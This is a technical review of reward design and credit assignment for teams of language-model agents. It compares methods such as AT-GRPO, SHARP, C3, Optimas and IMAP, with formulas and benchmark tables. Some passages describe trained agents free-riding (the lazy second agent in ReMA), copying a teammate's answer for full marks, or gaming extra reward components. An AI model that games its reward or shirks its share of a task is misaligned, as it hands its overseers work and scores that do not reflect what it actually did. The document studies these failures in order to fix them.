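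The experiments compared two versions: CoLLM-CC, in which one central critic sees every agent's history, and CoLLM-DC, in which each agent has its own critic that sees only that agent's history. In both, all agents receive the same reward. The coding task used a revised pair of models. In the two Minecraft building tasks, agents build giant letters or a house while spiders attack, and the scores measure how well the result overlaps with the design. All scores are percentages.

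| Task | Untrained pair in parallel | MAGRPO | CoLLM-DC | CoLLM-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 22.7 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Coding | 50.0 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Building letters | 5.9 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Building a house | 46.1 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

The central critic made little difference to the final coding score, but training with it became stable after about 2,000 steps, compared with about 5,000 for MAGRPO. The critic helped most in the letter-building task, which has four turns. In the house-building task, a single larger model trained with a critic scored 55.9 per cent, higher than any of the pairs.

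Longer tasks are hard for MAGRPO partly because of the way it takes samples. It writes $K$ joint responses at every turn and continues from each of them, so the number of outputs for $n$ agents over $H$ turns is

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

With $K = 4$, two agents write 40 outputs over two turns but 680 over four. Liu and colleagues therefore used $K = 2$ in Minecraft, which needs only 60 outputs but gives noisier updates. AT-GRPO needs at most 32 over four turns because it continues only from the best candidate, but this leaves unknown how the others would have turned out. A local score is attractive here because a program can compute it without playing out the rest of the attempt.

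The separate critics did badly on coding and building. Each had to predict a joint reward from a single agent's history while the teammate was also changing, and its estimates never settled. This doesn't count against local scores, which measure an agent's own work directly. The central critic also differs from a local score because it gives every agent the same signal at each turn. It makes the team reward less noisy over time but doesn't separate a good program from a bad test written in the same turn.

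### An agent that stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* measured how little the lazy agent contributed in ReMA, the two-agent system for mathematics problems mentioned earlier. A planner takes turns with a second agent that carries out the steps. Both agents share one model, and every turn receives the same final reward. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or only summarized what the planner had said.

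To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before ReMA's training, but afterward the second agent had much less than the planner. A prompt telling the agents not to give trivial responses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

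Accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 was 75.0 per cent for the untrained pair, 74.4 after training and 75.6 with the added prompt. The researchers took the fall from 75.0 to 74.4 as a performance drop that accompanied the laziness, but the difference is only three problems, which is well within chance. The measurements of influence are better evidence of laziness. The accuracy figures mainly suggest that training two agents brought no visible benefit.

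#### Why it happened

The researchers trace the problem to ReMA's practice of dividing each attempt's contribution by its number of turns $T$, which is meant to keep long attempts from dominating the update. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both succeed, but one takes two turns and the other four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so where the attempts diverge, training reinforces the choice that led to the short one about twice as strongly. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so this weighting favored them.

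The paper's formula implies that the same bias penalizes short attempts more when both fail, although the paper says it protects them. A weight of 1/2 makes a negative update larger too, so training discourages the choice that led to the short failure about twice as strongly. Dividing by $T$ therefore favors short attempts among successes and long ones among failures, and its overall effect on laziness depends on how often lazy attempts succeed. Removing the division reduced laziness in the experiments but did not eliminate it, and this evidence is more convincing than the theorem.

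AT-GRPO's formula averages over groups and doesn't divide by the number of turns in an attempt, so it lacks this bias. Its local scores also discourage the most obvious laziness, since a mathematics reasoner that writes nothing scores 0 on both components. But from the second turn on, the reasoner sees the tool agent's answer and is prompted to adopt it if it corrects a slip. A reasoner that always copies a correct answer gets full marks. Zhao and colleagues did not measure each agent's influence, so their results don't show how often the reasoner copied.

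#### A reward for influence

The full remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two signals to the final reward. One is a score for each step's influence. An estimate from a single attempt is unreliable because it may depend on how one sentence was worded, and generating several continuations for each step would take too much computation. Dr. MAMR therefore groups steps with similar meanings from different attempts at the same problem and averages their influence.

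The other signal is a checkable reward that gives the second agent credit when restarting helps. As this agent becomes more active, it writes more text that can mislead it later, so training lets it discard its earlier output, gather the planner's instructions again and start over.

The study lists a MATH500 score of 78.4 per cent for a fourth configuration, 4.0 points above ReMA and 3.4 above the untrained pair. This configuration is probably the full remedy, which combines all three changes. If so, the gain can't be attributed to the influence score alone.

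An influence score is a kind of local score because it is based on each step's own effects. Unlike AT-GRPO's component scores, it reflects whether a teammate used the work. But a confident wrong instruction that misleads the other agent can also score high, because it changes the next message a great deal. Only the final reward distinguishes helpful from harmful influence, so an influence score needs a team reward beside it even more than a test-based score does.

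### Evidence about the weights

Very little of this evidence concerns the choice of weights. Zhang found that practitioners had tuned every mixed weighting in the survey by hand, and that no entry adjusted its weights automatically in response to training. ECON, described earlier, does adjust its three weights, but it doesn't train the language models.

A reviewer on PREreview noticed the same gap in a paper on another multi-agent system, whose joint reward combines quality, speed and coordination cost. The reviewer points out that the paper never varies the three weights, so readers can't tell whether its results would hold with different ones.

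Zhao and colleagues say two studies from 2020 inspired AT-GRPO's reward mixture. Mao, Gong and Xiao studied packet routing, and Sheikh and Bölöni studied problems that combine individual and team rewards. Neither study tested how much each part of the mixture should count when the agents are language models.

Zhang suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that methods with many reward components tend to show smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with sparse rewards. SHARP, which estimates each agent's marginal contribution, is an example of the first kind, and Dr. MAS of the second. One possible reason is that each added component gives the agents another score to game. But the papers use different tasks, models and baselines, which could also explain the pattern, since a strong baseline leaves less room for improvement.

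The closest thing to a real test is the GDPO experiment with single models, in which halving the weight on answer length hardly changed the result. The formulas imply a similar result for AT-GRPO's coder. If all four programs in a group compile and run, their local scores differ only in the pass rate, and the weight on the pass rate cancels in the normalization. If 95 per cent of programs compile and run, and failures are independent, the coder's weights have no effect in about 81 per cent of groups. They matter in the other 19 per cent, and such groups become rarer as the coder improves.

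Sudoku should be more sensitive to the weights. Its reasoner can fill more cells but create more duplicate digits, so changing the weights can reverse the order of two candidates. A designer can estimate this sensitivity without training again by recomputing the totals from the recorded component scores with different weights and counting how often the best candidate changes. If it almost never changes and the advantages stay nearly the same, tuning the weights is probably a waste of effort. If it changes often, the weights are affecting what the team learns, and a few short training runs with different values would be worthwhile.

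## Other ways to set or replace the weights

Hand-tuning assumes that one set of weights can suit all of training. Some designers instead change the weights during training. Others measure or learn how much an agent's work contributes to the team, so they don't have to weight separate checks by hand.

### From own reward to team reward

OpenAI used a schedule for OpenAI Five, a team of five neural-network agents that beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each agent had its own reward for events such as earning gold or defeating an opponent. OpenAI mixed this reward, $\rho_i$, with the team's average, $\bar\rho$, using a number between 0 and 1 that it called team spirit:

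$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Early in training, a low $\tau$ gave each agent a clear signal about its own basic skills. OpenAI then raised $\tau$ so that the team's success mattered more.

The small game described earlier shows how $\tau$ changes an agent's incentives. When both agents choose action 1, each receives 5. If one switches to action 2, it receives 6 and its partner receives 1, an average of 3.5. With team spirit, the agent that switches receives $6 - 2.5\tau$, so it gains from switching only when $\tau$ is below 0.4. After the switch, the two rewards add up to 7 at every value of $\tau$, because the formula only moves reward between agents.

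The schedule needs no extra runs, but someone has to choose its timing. A policy that has settled on action 2 before $\tau$ passes 0.4 may rarely try action 1 again. The team term is an average of the agents' own rewards, so a badly designed component still counts when $\tau$ reaches 1. AT-GRPO's separate team reward doesn't have this problem. Team spirit was one part of a very large system, so the Dota 2 victory doesn't show how much it contributed.

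In AT-GRPO, changing the team spirit $\tau$ on a schedule might have no effect. If the candidates in a group differ only in the agent's own reward, the part of the total reward that varies in a team of $n$ agents is $(1 - \tau + \tau/n)\,\rho_i$. Normalization cancels the factor $(1 - \tau + \tau/n)$, whatever $\tau$ is. Team spirit affects the update only if the training program also computes how each candidate changes the teammates' rewards.

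### Marginal contribution

A difference reward measures an agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without the agent's action:

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(d_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions, and $d_i$ is a default that replaces agent $i$'s action, such as an empty message. The second term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so any change in that action that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount. Difference rewards are therefore factored, in Tumer and Wolpert's sense.

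The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, imagines the agents joining the team one at a time and averages what agent $i$ adds over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the result that a group $S$ would achieve, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that leaves out agent $i$.

Suppose the coder's program passes 60 per cent of the tests without a tester and 90 per cent with one. A tester alone produces no program, so no tests pass.

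| | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Adds if the coder joins first | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Adds if the tester joins first | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average of the two) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Difference reward | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's result of 0.90. The difference rewards add up to 1.20, because the 0.30 that the agents can achieve only together counts once for each of them. If two agents could each solve the task alone, both difference rewards would be 0, since removing just one agent would not stop the team from succeeding, but their Shapley values would be 0.5 each.

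An exact division can still give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose the coder can write one of two drafts. The first passes 40 per cent of tests alone and 90 per cent after the tester's feedback, while the second passes 70 per cent alone and 80 per cent after feedback. The first is better for the team, and the coder's difference reward is higher for it (0.9 against 0.8). The coder's Shapley value is higher for the second (0.75 against 0.65), because half the weight goes to the coder's score without the tester.

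Difference rewards need one extra result per agent, while Shapley values need a result for every possible group. For a team of seven, that means 7 extra results for difference rewards and up to 127 for Shapley values. When results vary by chance, each one must be an average over several runs.

### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this idea to teams that answer questions by searching the web and running code. One shared model plays a planner, which divides up the question, and workers, which carry out the parts. The method, SHARP, gives each agent a weighted sum of three terms:

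$$0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{marginal}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The team term is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the tool term measures how many of the agent's tool calls were valid. These weights add up to 1.9, but rescaling them to sum to 1 would hardly change the training, as with the tester's printed weights.

The paper calls the middle term Shapley-based, but its formula is a difference reward. The program hides one worker's contribution, gets a new final answer, and subtracts the new result from the original. The table gives a worker's reward before the tool term.

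| Original answer | Answer with the worker hidden | Marginal credit | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.8 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.9 |

The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average credit of all its workers, with harmful workers counted as zero. A planner that creates one essential worker therefore receives four times as much from this term as one that also creates three useless workers. Because a harmful worker counts the same as a useless one here, it lowers the planner's reward mainly through the team term.

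With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent on four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar team trained on the shared reward. The headline gain of 14.05 per cent is relative to the average of four multi-agent baselines, and the gain over MATPO, the best of them, is 5.7 per cent. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts, accuracy rose from 47.00 to 50.76 per cent. The test set has only 200 questions, so this is a difference of seven or eight answers and could be partly due to chance. SHARP scored highest on all four sets, though by only 0.19 points on one.

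Crediting only the planner gave 47.60 per cent on MuSiQue, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00. The full gain appeared only when both received credit.

Full marginal credit nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Even after training, only 13.0 per cent of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4 per cent had negative credit. For the other 83 per cent, hiding the worker made no difference, so the marginal term gave those workers zero credit.

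Marginal credit also depends on the answer key. In one example, the question asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reports that formal parties did not exist yet. With the worker hidden, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican", and the paper classes the worker as harmful. That party was apparently the answer in the key, so training would penalize the worker for good research.

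### Crediting a single message

Removing an agent's message can put its teammates in an unusual situation, because they may rarely see an empty message in normal work. *The Trace Is the State* proves that this can bias the estimate of the message's value, and that more runs don't remove the bias. The bias is the same for all candidate messages written at the same point in a run, so comparing those messages cancels it. It can still distort comparisons between agents or between different points.

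The paper's own method, C3, compares a message with others that the same agent could have written:

1. The program stops a recorded run at the point where an agent is about to write.
2. The agent writes $n$ alternative messages from the same prompt.
3. The rest of the team continues from each alternative to the end, $c$ times.
4. The program averages the final rewards for each alternative and subtracts the average for the others.

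With equal numbers of continuations, the advantage of alternative $j$ is

$$A_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j}\hat{Q}_k$$

where $\hat{Q}_j$ is its average final reward. For example, if one plan leads to a right answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

C3 doesn't need a local score. Like AT-GRPO, it compares outputs written for the same prompt, but it continues from every candidate, while AT-GRPO continues only from the one with the best immediate reward. In a coding team, C3 could therefore reward a test for its effect on the final program, which AT-GRPO's shared team reward probably can't do.

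The experiments trained two 4-billion-parameter models as a pair, with one writing a plan and the other solving the problem. Averaged over five training runs, the pair trained with C3 scored 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO and 69.3 for a method with a central critic. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4. These tests limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and different benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained pair by an average of 2.3 points and the critic method by 1.2, but this comparison used only one trained pair per method.

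The extra continuations don't always increase total computation. C3 generated two plans per problem and four solutions per plan, for a total of 10 messages. Eight separate runs would have taken 16, because each would have needed its own plan. However, longer exchanges between agents have more messages to evaluate and more work to replay after each one.

#### Noise and missing information

If the final reward has variance $\sigma^2$ after a given message, the noise in each advantage has variance

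$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

For a yes-or-no result that succeeds half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the standard deviation is about 0.29, and halving it would take 64 continuations instead of 16.

To test reliability, the researchers split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both gave the same ranking of the alternatives. The rank correlation for the first message was 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.16 with three agents and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message had much less effect on the final result in the ten-agent chain, although the noise also grew somewhat. By the paper's formula, reaching a reliability of 0.5 with ten agents would take about 130 continuations of each alternative instead of four.

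C3's estimates are unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. If a coding agent changes a database that the program can't restore, the continuations start from the wrong state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) notes that feeding recorded text back into a model may not recreate its original internal state. The C3 paper describes the resulting error as close to zero on average, so it should mostly add noise.

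According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, C3 generally uses a language model to estimate how a changed run would have ended. But in the current version of the C3 paper, the agents complete each changed run, and only that version supports the claim that the credit is unbiased.

### Learning a local score

Running every alternative to completion during training takes a lot of computation. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses a limited number of such runs to train a local reward model for each component of a system. A component can be a language model, another machine-learning model or a tool such as a document retriever. Optimas improves a component by adjusting its prompt, its parameters or a setting such as the number of documents to retrieve.

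The local reward $r_k$ should satisfy an alignment property. For any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ that component $k$ could produce from the same input $x_k$,

$$r_k(x_k,y) \ge r_k(x_k,y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

where the expectation covers what the later components might do. Because the condition includes equality, outputs with equal local rewards must have equal expected team results. This covers the ties that the AT-GRPO proof overlooked.

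Optimas repeats the following procedure:

1. Sample two outputs for a component, run the rest of the system several times from each, and label the one with the higher average result as better.
2. Train the local reward to score the better output higher, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_k(y^+) - r_k(y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $y^+$ is the better output.
3. Pick a component at random and improve it using its local reward.
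4. Keep the change only if it raises the team's result on 20 validation examples.
5. After a successful change, collect new comparisons and update the local rewards.

The last step is necessary because changing one component can make another's local reward wrong. In the earlier two-function example, a reward trained to favor string output from the helper becomes misleading once the main function requires lists.

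The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78.0 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 65.3 per cent on a medical task to 90.6 per cent on a coding task. The trained models therefore only partly achieve alignment. The proof of alignment assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Optimas scored highest on all five tasks. The table compares it with the unoptimized system and the best other result in the paper.

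| Task | Unoptimized | Best other result | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy (%) | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions, accuracy (%) | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical retrieval, ranking score (0 to 100) | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions, F1 (%) | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Coding, pass rate (%) | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.92 per cent over the best baseline, but on two tasks that calculation leaves out the highest competing score in the table. Including those scores lowers the average to about 10.6 per cent.

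In the coding system, which is the closest to a coder and tester, one component writes code, another writes tests and a third writes the final program. The system gained 2.2 points on 70 test problems, which is only one or two more problems solved.

Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full system runs per task, compared with about 800 for each of two prompt-tuning methods. So even with its initial comparisons, it didn't use more runs overall, at least for systems of this size.

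A learned reward can also copy a weakness of the team's measure. F1 compares the words in an answer with those in the reference, so extra words lower the score even if they are correct and useful. On the multi-step questions, the local reward for the answer-writing component came to give shorter outputs higher scores, and the optimized prompt limited their length.

Improving one component at a time can also leave the system stuck. In the two-function example, if only one agent switched from strings to lists, the validation step would reject the change. Wu and colleagues prove only that, under certain conditions, the method reaches a point where changing any one component cannot improve the result.

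### Learned weights that divide the team reward

AT-GRPO's convex weights combine several checks into one agent's score, and ECON's adjusted weights do the same for each answering model. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use weights that sum to one across the agents instead. Their method, IMAP, learns a reward $r_{i,t}$ for each agent at each step and combines these into a team reward:

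$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\,r_{i,t}, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

When the team reward is defined as the weighted sum of the local rewards, the weighted scores add up to it exactly. For example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and local rewards of 0.5 and 1.0, the team reward is $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. In AT-GRPO, by contrast, the agents' local scores can rise while the team reward stays the same.

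IMAP learns from completed attempts without any hand-written component scores. It takes two attempts with different final results and trains the model to give the better one a higher total. At each step, an agent's local reward has the form

$$r_i = q_i(o_i, a_i) - \gamma\,v_i(o'_i)$$

where $q_i$ scores the agent's action $a_i$ in its current situation $o_i$, $v_i$ scores its next situation $o'_i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training adjusts the weights $\alpha_i$ together with $q_i$, then holds them fixed while the agents update their policies.

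#### Why an exact division is not enough

Each agent's update uses its own local rewards, but its action can also affect what its teammates earn later. In the sum of an attempt's team rewards, each step after the first contributes a term proportional to $q_i - v_i$ for every agent. If $v_i$ equals the average of $q_i$ under the current policy in every situation, these terms average to zero, and each agent's own $q_i$ includes the full expected effect of its action on the learned team reward.

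If $v_i$ is too high in some situations and too low in others, an action that leads to those situations changes a teammate's later terms, and the agent's own update doesn't account for this. Bui and colleagues bound the resulting error based on how much the gap varies between situations. The bound applies to updates that use the full return, but their main experiments used a slightly shortened return.

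The problem also appeared in a small task with two agents, where changing the local functions changed the direction of the agents' updates even though the total team reward stayed the same. So checking that the shares add up to the team reward doesn't establish that the agents are learning the right thing.

#### Results in games

The experiments trained small neural networks, not language models, and revealed the team's result only at the end. In battles between two teams of ten Protoss units in the game StarCraft II, a standard method trained directly on the result never won. A learned team reward without IMAP's structure won 21.4 per cent of battles. IMAP's team reward won 31.7 per cent when every agent received the same signal and 33.6 per cent when each received a separate local signal.

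The local signals added between 0.5 and 3.7 points across nine types of battle. They helped more in a simulated hopping task, raising the score from 296 to 361, while the IMAP team reward alone did no better there than the simpler learned reward.

IMAP needs no extra runs, but it learns nothing from two attempts with the same result, so it gets no useful comparisons from a team that never succeeds on a win-or-lose task. It also uses only which attempt was better, so it may not recover how much better a large success is than a small one.

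Learned weights are harder to interpret than hand-set ones because training can double an agent's weight and halve its local rewards without changing that agent's contribution to the team reward. A weight of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the agent did 60 per cent of the work.

### Credit from a language-model judge

Some tasks have no automatic check for each agent's part. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask a language model whether an agent's action helped the team. The prompt describes the situation before and after the action from that agent's point of view. It can also tell the model to assume that an undecided teammate will act well, to keep the agent from waiting for that teammate.

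A small network then learns a score $\sigma_i$ for each situation that agrees with the judge's rankings, and the agent's reward is the change in that score:

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o'_i) - \sigma_i(o_i)$$

An agent that stays still gets 0. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but it doesn't set the final score to zero, so the shaping guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

The experiments used three small games and again trained small networks. In one game, two agents had to press separate switches to open a door. With GPT-4o as the judge, the agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than with the usual team rewards. The judge ranked pairs of sampled situations before training (4,400 pairs in this game), so it didn't have to assess every step. Agents trained on rankings from Llama 3.1 8B, with one query per pair, didn't learn a useful policy.

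#### Random errors and bias

Asking the judge more than once helps if its errors are random. If it prefers the later situation in a share $p$ of its answers, the ranking model fits best when the reward is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reward is about 2.2 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.85 when $p$ is 0.7, and zero when the judge is evenly split. The reward is therefore small when the judge's answers are inconsistent, instead of being a strong signal in an arbitrary direction.

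Lin and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors by randomly reversing some rankings. In the switch game, training failed with one ranking per pair that was right 70 per cent of the time. With four such rankings per pair, training produced some useful policies. The agents reached the best return with four rankings per pair that were each right 80 per cent of the time.

A biased judge is a different problem because it keeps making the same mistake. If it prefers the worse situation in 90 per cent of its answers, the reward for moving there is about +2.2, and more queries would only measure this preference more accurately. For example, a judge that mistakes long tests for thorough ones would train a tester to write longer tests.

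The random reversals don't test for this, but another result gives a mild example. For a rescue game, the researchers wrote a ranking rule that always put clearing blocked paths first for one agent, even when removing a harmless piece of rubble on the way would have been quicker. Agents trained with this rule learned slightly more slowly than those trained with GPT-4o's rankings.

A judge may also be unable to tell what will help later components. When Wu and colleagues gave 20 examples to GPT-4o and asked it to score outputs, it ranked pairs correctly 49.5 per cent of the time, about as well as guessing. Their learned rewards did much better because they were trained on the results of actual runs.

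### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method needs and how easily a designer can check the credit it assigns. Extra runs are attempts beyond those that training already collects.

| Method | Extra runs | Automatic checks needed | What is exact | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed component weights | None | Each component and the team result | The range of the local score | High, since the formula is readable |
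| Team spirit | None | Each agent's own reward | The total across agents | High, if the schedule is recorded |
| Difference rewards, including SHARP | One per agent, often partial | Team result | The effect of replacing an action with the chosen default | Medium, by repeating the run |
| Shapley values | Up to one per possible group | Team result | The shares add up to the team result | Low for large teams |
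| C3 | Several partial runs per message | Final result | The average credit, if the record is complete | Medium, because results are noisy |
| Optimas | Partial runs to train and update the local rewards | Team result | Nothing in practice | Low, though designers can test sample outputs |
| IMAP | None | Which attempt did better | The division of the learned team reward | Low |
| Language-model judge | None | None | Nothing | Medium for the rankings, low for the trained reward |

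A designer can also use one method to check another, for example by keeping AT-GRPO's fixed weights and using C3 on a small sample to see whether higher local scores lead to better final results. With a coder and tester over four turns, an average of 3.5 outputs follow each message. Checking 50 messages, with four alternatives for each message and four continuations of each alternative, would therefore take about 2,800 extra outputs, roughly as many as AT-GRPO generates for 88 training problems. If the tests with the highest local scores didn't lead to better programs, the designer would have good reason to change the components of the tester's score before tuning their weights.
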